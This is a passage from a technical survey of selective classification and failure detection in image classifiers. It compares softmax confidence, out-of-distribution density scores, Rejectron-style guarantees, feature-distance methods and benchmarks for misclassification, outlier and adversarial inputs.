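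At λ = 1, a constant threshold of 0.0011 is optimal. The fooled input passes this threshold, although its label has a 99% chance of being wrong, because rejecting it would carry a slightly larger penalty than answering. The stricter threshold of 0.0292, which caught the fooled input earlier, is optimal only under other assumptions, such as that half of all inputs are outliers and answering an outlier is penalized nearly three times as heavily as a mistake. So the penalties that justify a joint test give little weight to wrong labels.

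### Why softmax confidence can rank unseen classes backwards

Softmax confidence estimates 1 − r(x) and leaves out g(x). Narasimhan and colleagues examine the effect of this omission when the outliers are a class missing from the training data.

Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs also receives airplanes. For one blurry picture, the true probabilities are 50% cat, 40% dog and 10% airplane. For another, they are 10% cat, 1% dog and 89% airplane. The network has only learned to divide probability between cats and dogs. Even if it does this perfectly, its confidence in "cat" is 0.50 / 0.90, or 56%, for the first picture and 0.10 / 0.11, or 91%, for the second. A confidence threshold would therefore reject the first picture before the second, even though the second is probably an airplane.

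In general, let q be the true probability of the unseen class and m the highest true probability among the known classes. The network's confidence is m / (1 − q). For detecting the unseen class, the best rule is to reject if q exceeds some threshold t, which is equivalent to

confidence > m / (1 − t).

For a given m, the rule rejects predictions with high confidence, whereas the usual test rejects those with low confidence. But m differs from picture to picture and isn't available to the network, so the rule doesn't justify rejecting every confident prediction. If ten known classes are equally probable, the confidence is 10% whether q is 1% or 99%, so no confidence threshold can separate the two cases.

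### Experiments with two scores

Since r(x) and g(x) are unknown, a developer has to estimate them. Narasimhan and colleagues used softmax confidence for r(x) and one of two existing outlier scores for g(x), then added the two estimates as the rule prescribes. The first outlier score was the total size of the network's internal features. The second, a residual score, measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which training features mostly vary.

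The table gives the average penalty for accepted predictions over a range of rejection rates, so lower is better. Half of the test images were outliers, and accepting a prediction on one carried three times the penalty of a misclassification.

| Training data and outliers | Confidence alone | With feature size | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.318 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100, textures | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.461 |
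| ImageNet, CelebA | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet, textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 |

Adding a second score to confidence can substantially improve or worsen the results, depending on how good that score is. On ImageNet, adding the residual score beat confidence alone for five of eight outlier sets, while adding feature size made the results worse for all eight. SIRC, an earlier method, multiplies the two scores instead, which is not the optimal form according to the theory. With feature size on ImageNet, SIRC still did better than the sum on every set. The optimal rule assumes accurate scores, and a different formula may be less sensitive to errors in them.

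Another version learned the density ratio g(x) from a "wild" sample, an unlabelled mixture of ordinary images and outliers. A classifier trained to tell ordinary images from the mixture estimates p_mix(x) / p(x). If a share s of the mixture is ordinary, this ratio equals s + (1 − s) g(x), so g(x) can be calculated once s is known. The researchers estimated s from images that were certainly ordinary, for which g(x) is zero and the ratio equals s.

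With CIFAR-100 and a mixture containing 10% outliers of the same kind as the test outliers, this version gave the best results on five of seven outlier sets. In another experiment, the training outliers came from a general collection of random images, and a version trained without outliers did better than this one on four of five sets.

Franc and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with known densities. They required each method to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of outliers. A threshold on r(x) couldn't meet both targets, but a threshold on g(x) did, with an error rate of 15.7% among the accepted ordinary inputs. The best weighted sum lowered that error rate to 13.3%.

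On real images they added softmax confidence to a score based on the distance to similar training images, and the gains were much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 network, with at least 80% of ordinary images accepted, the error rate was 0.676% with confidence alone, 0.665% with distance alone and 0.652% with both. Among 8,000 accepted images, the sum made about two fewer errors than confidence alone. The paper states that the sums outperform the other methods on all metrics, but several of its results are ties, and on MNIST another method was better at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

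Franc and colleagues choose the weight μ from targets, using a validation set that includes outliers. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) later proved in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn the optimal rule from ordinary data alone. Their method, POSCOD, learns it from ordinary data plus an unlabelled mixture of ordinary data and outliers.

Researchers still rarely test for both failures together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) says that current metrics largely treat ordinary and OOD inputs separately, even for methods like SIRC that aim to handle both.

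### Comparing correct predictions with wrong ones

The combined rule penalises an outlier even if its label is right, so it may reject a cartoon of a cat that the network labelled correctly. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid this by dropping the distinction between ordinary inputs and outliers. They apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma to a different pair of groups, the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and those that it gets wrong, wherever they come from. The optimal score is then

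p_correct(x) / p_wrong(x),

where each density describes the inputs in one group. If the classifier is wrong on every outlier, this score ranks inputs exactly as Chow's rule does for the whole mixture, with every rejection costing the same.

To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh split the training images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. For one score, they fit a Gaussian to the features of each class within each group and compare a new input's distances to the two groups. Another score compares the input's average log-distance to the nearest correctly labelled images with its average to the nearest mislabelled ones. They also add either score to the gap between the two highest logits.

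The tests mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered versions, such as sketches and corrupted images, whose labels were still valid. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, softmax confidence averaged 0.264 for the EVA network. The logit gap alone scored 0.172, the comparison of bell curves 0.180, and their sum 0.157. Most of the improvement over softmax therefore came from the logit gap, which is simpler and was already known. On product reviews, the best sum improved the score only from 0.401 to 0.387.

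The proofs assume accurate densities, and the proof for the sum also assumes that the densities multiply in a particular way. The method also needs examples of the classifier's mistakes. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few mistakes on that data, and they may not resemble the ones it makes later.

### What an attacker changes

An attacker undermines both terms of the combined rule. The density ratio g(x) relies on outliers coming from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can study the rule and then choose inputs that pass. If an altered image has a typical value of p(x), a ratio based on evenly spread outliers will be low.

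The true conditional risk would still reveal the wrong label, but a verifier that takes r(x) from the attacked classifier has only that classifier's estimate. In the two-class example, the input that fools the classifier has a true risk of 0.989. If the classifier assigns 99% confidence to the wrong label, the estimated risk is 0.01, the sum is about 0.015, and the rule accepts the wrong prediction.

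An attack changes the distribution of inputs. Suppose an attacker finds one image that the classifier gets wrong and submits thousands of copies. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, but such a dense cluster would be very unlikely under the training distribution. A verifier can detect the cluster by examining a whole batch of unlabelled inputs.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use unlabelled batches in *Beyond Perturbations* to prove guarantees that need no density estimates and hold however far an attacker changes an input. They consider two labels and assume that the true labelling function f belongs to a known class of functions C. They measure the complexity of C by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that functions in C can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3.

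Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs:

1. Find a classifier h in C that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Look for another function c in C that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs still accepted, measured against the whole batch.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2.
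4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. If they made up more, f would have qualified as c in step 2, because f agrees with h on the training data. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same distribution.

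In the strongest version, an attacker who knows the training data, h, f and the algorithm replaces any number of test inputs with anything at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that are accepted and mislabelled is at most

ε* = √(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n,

and the algorithm would also reject at most a share ε* of the original, unaltered inputs. There can be no such limit on rejections of the altered inputs, since the attacker may replace the whole batch with noise.

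For a VC dimension d of 10 and n = 100,000 training examples, ε* is about 6%. For a VC dimension of a million, getting below 5% would take almost 30 billion training examples and as many test inputs, so the bound gives no useful assurance for large neural networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the slow improvement with n is unavoidable for some classes. The error here is roughly √(d/n), compared with roughly d/n in ordinary learning without an attacker.

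A limit on the share of errors also doesn't protect any single prediction. If ε* is 6%, an attacker who alters 5,000 of 100,000 inputs could succeed with all 5,000 without violating the guarantee. So the result is more relevant to spam, where attackers need many messages to get through, than to a single altered image.

The assumptions also rule out ambiguous inputs, since f is fixed and belongs to C. Goldwasser and colleagues examine a weaker assumption, that some function in C has an error rate of at most η on both training and test data. They prove that no algorithm can then guarantee error and rejection rates both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%. Steps 1 and 2 also require finding the function in C with the fewest errors on a given dataset, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes.

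Another version, URejectron, needs no training labels. It looks for pairs of functions that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. A developer can combine it with a separately trained classifier, though URejectron may reject more inputs than necessary.

The researchers tested a simplified URejectron, which trains one model to tell training inputs from test inputs, on eight handwritten lowercase letters. Half of the test set was ordinary letters. For the other half, the attacker took one misclassified example of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies, each with a tiny change to one pixel. The method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

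SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, rejected only 24% of this test set, and its reported error rate was 77%. That rate must refer to the copies alone, because the other half of the set was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no errors. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was only 0.8%. A method that evaluates inputs one at a time may therefore handle natural outliers well and still fail on a repeated error.

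### Later guarantees

Two papers by the same pair of researchers improved on these results within a year. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced the search for the function that makes the fewest errors with an easier problem, reliable learning, which tolerates noise in only one of the two labels. They also proved that no easier problem would suffice, because reliable learning is equivalent to the task it is used to solve.

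Kalai and Kanade's *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) returns to Chow's fixed price for a rejection. Their algorithm considers every function that fits the training data and chooses the rejections that minimise the worst possible cost. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs λ, the average cost is at most

λ × (share of altered inputs) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

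This bound is as good as the one you would get by knowing which inputs were altered and rejecting exactly those. With λ = 0.3, a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 examples and 5% of inputs altered, the bound is about 1.9%. The algorithm avoids the √(d/n) limit because it minimises the total loss on the test inputs and doesn't separately bound rejections of ordinary inputs.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave efficient algorithms that need no such search, for halfspaces (classifiers that separate two labels with a flat boundary) and some other classes. These algorithms rely on training data that follow a Gaussian distribution, according to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Without any assumption about the training distribution, handling even halfspaces is at least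 as hard as solving a problem that has been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner get the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test data. They also prove that rejecting individual inputs is computationally no harder than deciding whether to reject a whole test set.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that receives inputs one at a time instead of in a batch, with some inputs coming from an attacker. The learner sees the correct label after each prediction and is not penalized for abstaining on the attacker's inputs. If it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can make few mistakes while rarely abstaining on ordinary inputs, and the number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension.

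An algorithm that doesn't know that distribution can perform much worse. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) cites proofs that for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, any such algorithm must make on the order of √T mistakes or √T needless abstentions over T inputs. Montasser's own algorithm doesn't need to know the distribution and allows arbitrary labels, so no function in the class has to label every input correctly. Its needless abstentions and its mistakes beyond those of the best function in the class each grow roughly as T^(2/3), ignoring factors that depend on the class. For a million inputs, T^(2/3) is 10,000. The result covers halfspaces and neural networks with simple on-off units.

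## Scores taken from the classifier's own layers, and results on all three failures

The optimal rule combines the risk that a label is wrong with a measure of how unusual the input is. Models of raw pixels estimate both poorly, because an image's likelihood depends mostly on its background and texture. But the classifier has already reduced the image to a shorter list of features that help tell the classes apart. A density over these features has fewer dimensions to cover, and a developer can fit one without retraining the classifier.

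### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Let h(x) be the features in the last layer before the logits. From the training images, they compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score is

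M(x) = max_c [ −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) ].

The product is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from the class mean relative to the typical spread in each direction. If the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, M(x) is twice their log-density under the closest class, plus a constant.

Lee and colleagues justify the bell curves by a link to softmax. Multiplying out the squared distance gives the terms hᵀΣ⁻¹h, −2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h and μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. The first is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The rest is linear in h, so the posterior has exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. The distance still includes the first term, which grows as the features move away from all the classes. But a softmax posterior doesn't imply bell-shaped classes. Better evidence for the bell curves is that choosing the closest class was about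 as accurate as the network's ordinary output.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.899 and the distance had one of 0.939. Two additions raised the distance's AUROC to 0.991, which Che and colleagues' verifier narrowly beat. One changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises M(x) before computing the score. The other computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, using weights that a small regression model learns from validation samples. For the weights to be useful, these samples must include examples of what the detector should reject. Lee and colleagues found that weights learned from the simple one-step attack also worked on stronger attacks.

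They designed the score for OOD inputs and attacks. It suits ordinary misclassifications less well, because it measures the distance to the closest class, and a misclassified image can lie near the centre of the wrong class. In the two-class example, the true posterior separates the best classifier's correct predictions from its errors with an AUROC of 0.90, while the distance to the nearest centre reaches only 0.74. The distance penalises inputs beyond the two centres, where the label is clear, as heavily as inputs between them. Adding 100 coordinates that carry no information about the label lowers the distance's AUROC to 0.51 and leaves the posterior's at 0.90. Shin and Kim also find that in practice, feature scores built for OOD detection consistently do worse than softmax confidence on ordinary misclassifications, often by a wide margin.

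### A feature density without labels

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, tested a feature density on all three failures. They ignore the labels and model the features of all training images as a mixture of K bell curves,

p(h) = Σ_k π_k N(h; μ_k, Σ_k),

where π_k is the weight of the k-th curve and each Σ_k is diagonal. They used 100 or 1,000 curves and rejected an image if p(h) was below a threshold. This is a marginal test, since the predicted label plays no part in it.

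The classifiers were a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with accuracies of 72.8% and 80.2%. For comparison, Shao and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on the images themselves. Its likelihoods had almost the same distribution for correctly and wrongly classified test images, so they were nearly useless for finding mistakes. The mixture was much better, doing about as well as calibrated softmax confidence on the Wide ResNet, though worse on the DenseNet. An autoencoder and a flow, both more flexible density models, found fewer mistakes than the mixture did from the same features.

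A marginal density of features can reveal mistakes because training pushes the classes apart, so an image that might belong to either of two classes is likely to land in the sparse region between them. The PixelCNN, by contrast, contains no information about the classifier.

The table gives the AUROC for OOD images, with the DenseNet first and the Wide ResNet second. The PixelCNN doesn't depend on the classifier.

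| OOD images | Feature mixture | Feature distance | Calibrated softmax | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.957 / 0.814 | 0.944 / 0.759 | 0.806 / 0.786 | 0.202 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.968 / 0.850 | 0.953 / 0.804 | 0.740 / 0.826 | 0.821 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.932 / 0.873 | 0.945 / 0.793 | 0.859 / 0.860 | 0.007 |

The choice of classifier matters as much as the choice of score. Both feature scores perform much worse on the Wide ResNet, although it is the more accurate of the two classifiers. On this network, the distance score performs worse than softmax on all three datasets.

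Shao and colleagues tested adversarial examples made with one-step and repeated gradient attacks on the classifier alone. The mixture's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, depending on the attack and the network, while softmax confidence was unreliable.

They also tried to correct mistakes by moving an image's features towards higher density before classifying them. This raised the DenseNet's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points and at best left the Wide ResNet's unchanged, because it created new mistakes as it fixed old ones. So although low feature density is associated with mistakes, raising it rarely restores the right label.

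### Reading the logits as a joint density

The logits themselves also define a density, as the earlier studies of energy assumed. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, write the joint density as

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

where f_y(x) is the logit of label y. Nobody can compute the constant Z for a deep network, but it is the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking.

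Three standard scores follow from this density. Softmax confidence is the posterior probability of the predicted label. The energy score, log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)), is the log-marginal density of the input plus a constant. The largest logit is the log-joint density of the input and its predicted label, plus the same constant. Comparing the three scores tests whether a joint criterion built from the logits improves on the posterior and the marginal density used separately.

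*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* provides such a comparison for ordinary misclassifications. The researchers took four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained the last layer of each on each of three datasets: STL-10 and Intel-Scene, which contain photographs, and OCTMNIST, which contains retinal scans. The table gives the average AUROC.

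| Dataset | Softmax (posterior) | Largest logit (joint) | Energy (marginal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.794 |
| STL-10 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Intel-Scene | 0.892 | 0.722 | 0.686 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.767 |

Adding the marginal density to the posterior made mistakes harder to find on every dataset, as the two-class example predicts, although these densities may be far from the true ones. The researchers suggest that the short training of the last layer left the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

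Grathwohl and colleagues tried to train the network so that its density would be meaningful. They split log p(x, y) into log p(x) + log p(y|x), trained the second term as usual, and trained the first by generating samples from the model and making them less probable than real images. On CIFAR-10 the network was 92.9% accurate, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier. Training log p(x|y) directly instead gave only 30.1% accuracy.

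The trained density detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.67. This was far above Glow's 0.05, but below the 0.89 from the same network's softmax confidence and the 0.93 from an ordinary network's. Giving Glow class labels raised its AUROC only to 0.07, so class conditioning seems unlikely to explain why Che and colleagues' Glow verifier succeeded on the same pair of datasets.

### What a classifier never learned

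All these scores depend on what the classifier learned to represent. Li and colleagues object that training a network to separate a fixed list of classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from anything else.

They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The training task doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the two animals overlapped heavily in the network's features. The feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A more accurate density of the same features could hardly do much better, because they lack the necessary information, which is still present in the pixels.

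To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from examples of both ordinary and OOD features, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even the oracle made errors on difficult OOD sets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear oracle might separate the groups better. Increasing scale reduced the errors only slowly. With features from ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from unfamiliar classes.

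A second experiment examined features that are useless for the task. Li and colleagues used OOD examples to select the most informative directions in feature space and measured distance only along those. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

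Li and colleagues also tested how poorly logits distinguish images with uncertain labels from out-of-distribution images. ImageNet photographs that show several objects receive uncertain predictions even though they are in-distribution. Scores based on the logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about close-ups of striped textures as about ordinary images. Adding the feature distance to softmax confidence helped some networks on textures but did not clearly help on the other two OOD sets.

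Measuring uncertainty about a network's parameters doesn't solve the problem either. This uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data is added, whether or not OOD inputs exist. In a test with three classes, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

### One score on every failure

Capelli and colleagues compared several scores on all three failures, including one of their own that follows the prediction through many layers. Their method, called MACS, has five steps:

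1. Compress the input of each selected layer to a short list of numbers, keeping the directions that affect the layer's output most.
2. Group the compressed training examples into clusters, using a mixture of bell curves.
3. Count how often each label occurs in each cluster. For a new image, this turns its cluster memberships into a set of label probabilities for every layer.
4. Arrange these probabilities in a table with one row per label and one column per layer. For each class, combine the tables of training images that the network labelled correctly and confidently into a reference table.
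5. Score a new image by the cosine similarity between its own table and the reference table of its predicted label.

Like a deep verifier network, MACS checks whether the input fits the predicted label, but it uses similarity instead of a likelihood. It needs no examples of OOD or attacked images.

Capelli and colleagues took two networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-100. VGG16 reached 77.0% accuracy, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, reached 86.6%. MACS used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16. The OOD images came from SVHN and from Places365, a collection of scenes. Some attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps, while others limited the total distance between the original and altered images. The researchers kept only the attacks that turned a correct label into a wrong one.

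The table gives the AUROC for VGG16 first and ViT-B/16 second. The feature distance is the single-layer version of Lee and colleagues' score.

| Failure | Softmax | MACS | Feature Squeezing | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassifications | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.72 |
| OOD, Places365 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| OOD, SVHN | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.45 / 0.90 |
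| DeepFool | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.74 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.75 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.80 |

With both networks, softmax confidence is best at finding misclassifications but close to guessing on the last two attacks. MACS never falls that low, because the earlier layers still contain traces of the original image, but it is somewhat less accurate than softmax confidence on misclassifications. The feature distance is excellent on Places365 with the transformer but worse than guessing on misclassifications with VGG16.

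The multi-layer version of the distance shows how much a detector can depend on its training examples. With the transformer, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on Places365 when it learned its layer weights from other Places365 images, but 0.03 when it learned them from SVHN. In the second case, it ranked nearly every Places365 image as more trustworthy than the ordinary images.

A deployed system has to use one threshold for all three failures, because the kind of failure can't be known in advance. Capelli and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of correctly classified ordinary images passed. They then measured the share of inputs that wrongly passed, averaged over twelve tests: misclassifications, two OOD sets, four attacks and five strengths of image corruption, such as blur. Every score they compared wrongly accepted more than half of the inputs on average. MACS accepted 60% with VGG16 and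 53% with the transformer, compared with 63% and 60% for softmax confidence. Feature Squeezing tied with MACS on VGG16 and accepted 57% with the transformer, but it took about 290 times as long as the VGG16 prediction itself, whereas MACS took about 3 times as long.

### Attacks aimed at the score

Capelli and colleagues don't describe an attack on MACS itself, so the attack results in the table show only how it performs against attackers who don't take it into account. The projection, the bell curves and the cosine similarity all have gradients that an attacker could follow to make the intermediate layers agree with the wrong label.

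*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* includes an attack of this kind on a different score. The researchers apply six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blurring, and measure how little the label and confidence change. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness steps. Softmax confidence scored 0.37 at 2 steps and 0.02 at 8 steps, where the attacked images received higher confidence than almost all clean ones. The feature distance scored 0.72 at 2 steps and 0.88 at 8.

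The researchers then had the attacker also favor predictions that stay the same under the six changes. With a heavy weight on this goal and a limit of 8 brightness steps, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.05, but only 9% of the attacks still fooled the classifier. They conclude that an attacker can rarely fool both the classifier and the detector. But with a lighter weight, 86% of the attacks fooled the classifier, and the detector's AUROC still fell considerably, to 0.67.

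An attacker can also start with an OOD image and alter it until the detector accepts it, which combines two failures that most tests treat separately. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) note that leading OOD detectors are highly vulnerable to such changes. Some earlier detectors that alter the input resist only attacks that raise the score or only attacks that lower it. Their method instead computes the score for many noisy copies of the image, takes the median, and gives a bonus to images whose scores vary little. This improved the AUROC under attack by up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods.

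### What counts as a failure

Capelli and colleagues' average counts a blurred photograph as an input to reject even if the network labels it correctly. Five of the twelve tests consist of such corrupted images. Without those five, MACS no longer beats softmax confidence on VGG16. It accepts 56% of the remaining inputs that should be rejected, compared with 55% for softmax confidence and 48% for Feature Squeezing. On the transformer, MACS and Feature Squeezing each accept 41%, and softmax confidence accepts 49%.

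Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise this ambiguity across the whole field. They distinguish between a failure label, which records whether the classifier was wrong, and an outlier label, which records whether the image came from a different source. Suppose a classifier that separates apes from bears receives an ape of a species that wasn't in its training data and answers "ape". A detector that accepts this prediction is right under the failure label but wrong under the outlier label. The outlier label also treats a misclassified ordinary image as one to accept, so a detector can score perfectly on an OOD benchmark without catching any of these mistakes.

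Jaeger and colleagues recommend the failure label whenever there is a classifier whose errors matter. Their measure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, a random score gives 0.10 and a perfect ranking gives 0.005. Unlike AUROC, this measure also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. A method that makes the classifier worse can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect, but those mistakes also raise the average error rate.

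They compared scores from several research fields on corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes, using medical and wildlife images as well as the usual datasets. The plain softmax score was the best overall. In tests with new classes, they left out misclassified ordinary images so that the result would reflect only the new classes. This rule favours the softmax score less than it might seem to. A benchmark that included both the misclassified images and the new classes would reward a score for handling the two failures together.

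### One threshold or two

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports such a benchmark. It mixes ordinary and OOD images and counts an accepted prediction as an error if the label is wrong or the image is OOD. It also allows systems that accept a prediction only if an OOD score and softmax confidence each pass a separate threshold.

The table gives the average error rate among accepted predictions, so lower is better. "Near" OOD images resemble the training data, as CIFAR-10 resembles CIFAR-100, while "far" ones include digits and textures. The networks were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a transformer for ImageNet.

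| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (posterior) | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Largest logit (joint) | 0.204 | 0.346 | 0.303 | 0.157 |
| Energy (marginal) | 0.206 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| Feature distance | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Softmax plus a residual score, summed | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Softmax and feature distance, two thresholds | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

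The joint score falls between its two parts in every column. It beats softmax confidence only for CIFAR-100 with far OOD images, where the marginal density does just as well. The sum, which follows Narasimhan and colleagues' optimal rule, helps on CIFAR-100 and hurts slightly on ImageNet. A second threshold on the feature distance helps most on ImageNet, although the distance alone does no better than softmax there.

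The two-threshold figures are optimistic because the measure uses the test images to select the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. The second threshold can be set low enough to accept everything, so two thresholds can't do worse than softmax alone, whatever the second score is.

A fairer experiment set the thresholds using CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then used MNIST digits as the OOD set. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing an OOD score. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted predictions that are correct and the share of ordinary images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Softmax confidence alone had an F1 of 24.4%, ReAct alone 24.9% and both together 26.0%. Thresholds chosen on the test images would have given 27.2%, 30.3% and 31.9%. Adding ReAct to softmax confidence still helped, but by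 1.6 percentage points instead of 4.7.

Shin and Kim add that across nine ImageNet networks, the better softmax confidence ranked the predictions, the less combining it with a second score improved the ranking.

### Training for one failure at the expense of another

Changing the training can also improve detection of one failure and worsen detection of another. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* gives CutMix as an example, a method that trains a network on images with patches pasted in from other images. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% and improved detection of MNIST digits, but softmax confidence became worse at ranking ordinary mistakes. On the mixed benchmark with near OOD images, the average error rate rose from 0.202 to 0.258.

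Training on OOD images has a similar drawback. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to be uncertain about a large collection of outliers. It became better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, though not MNIST digits. But its accuracy fell on ordinary images, and fell by more than 10% on altered images with valid labels. Detection can therefore improve on an OOD benchmark while the classifier makes more of the errors that count as failures.

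Some training methods help detect both misclassified and OOD inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) starts from the requirement that a confidence score should separate correct predictions from both kinds of input. Its method searches for flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes barely affect the training loss. It was meant for finding misclassifications, but it also improved OOD detection on average over six OOD datasets.

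*From Misclassifications to Outliers* combines a search for flat minima, stronger image alterations during training and an average over the network's recent parameters. With softmax confidence as the only score, this lowered the average error rate on the mixed CIFAR-100 benchmark from 0.202 to 0.173 for near OOD images and from 0.368 to 0.314 for far ones. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the gain comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes. For both kinds of OOD image, the error rate fell more than it did when a second threshold, on feature distance, was added to the ordinary network.
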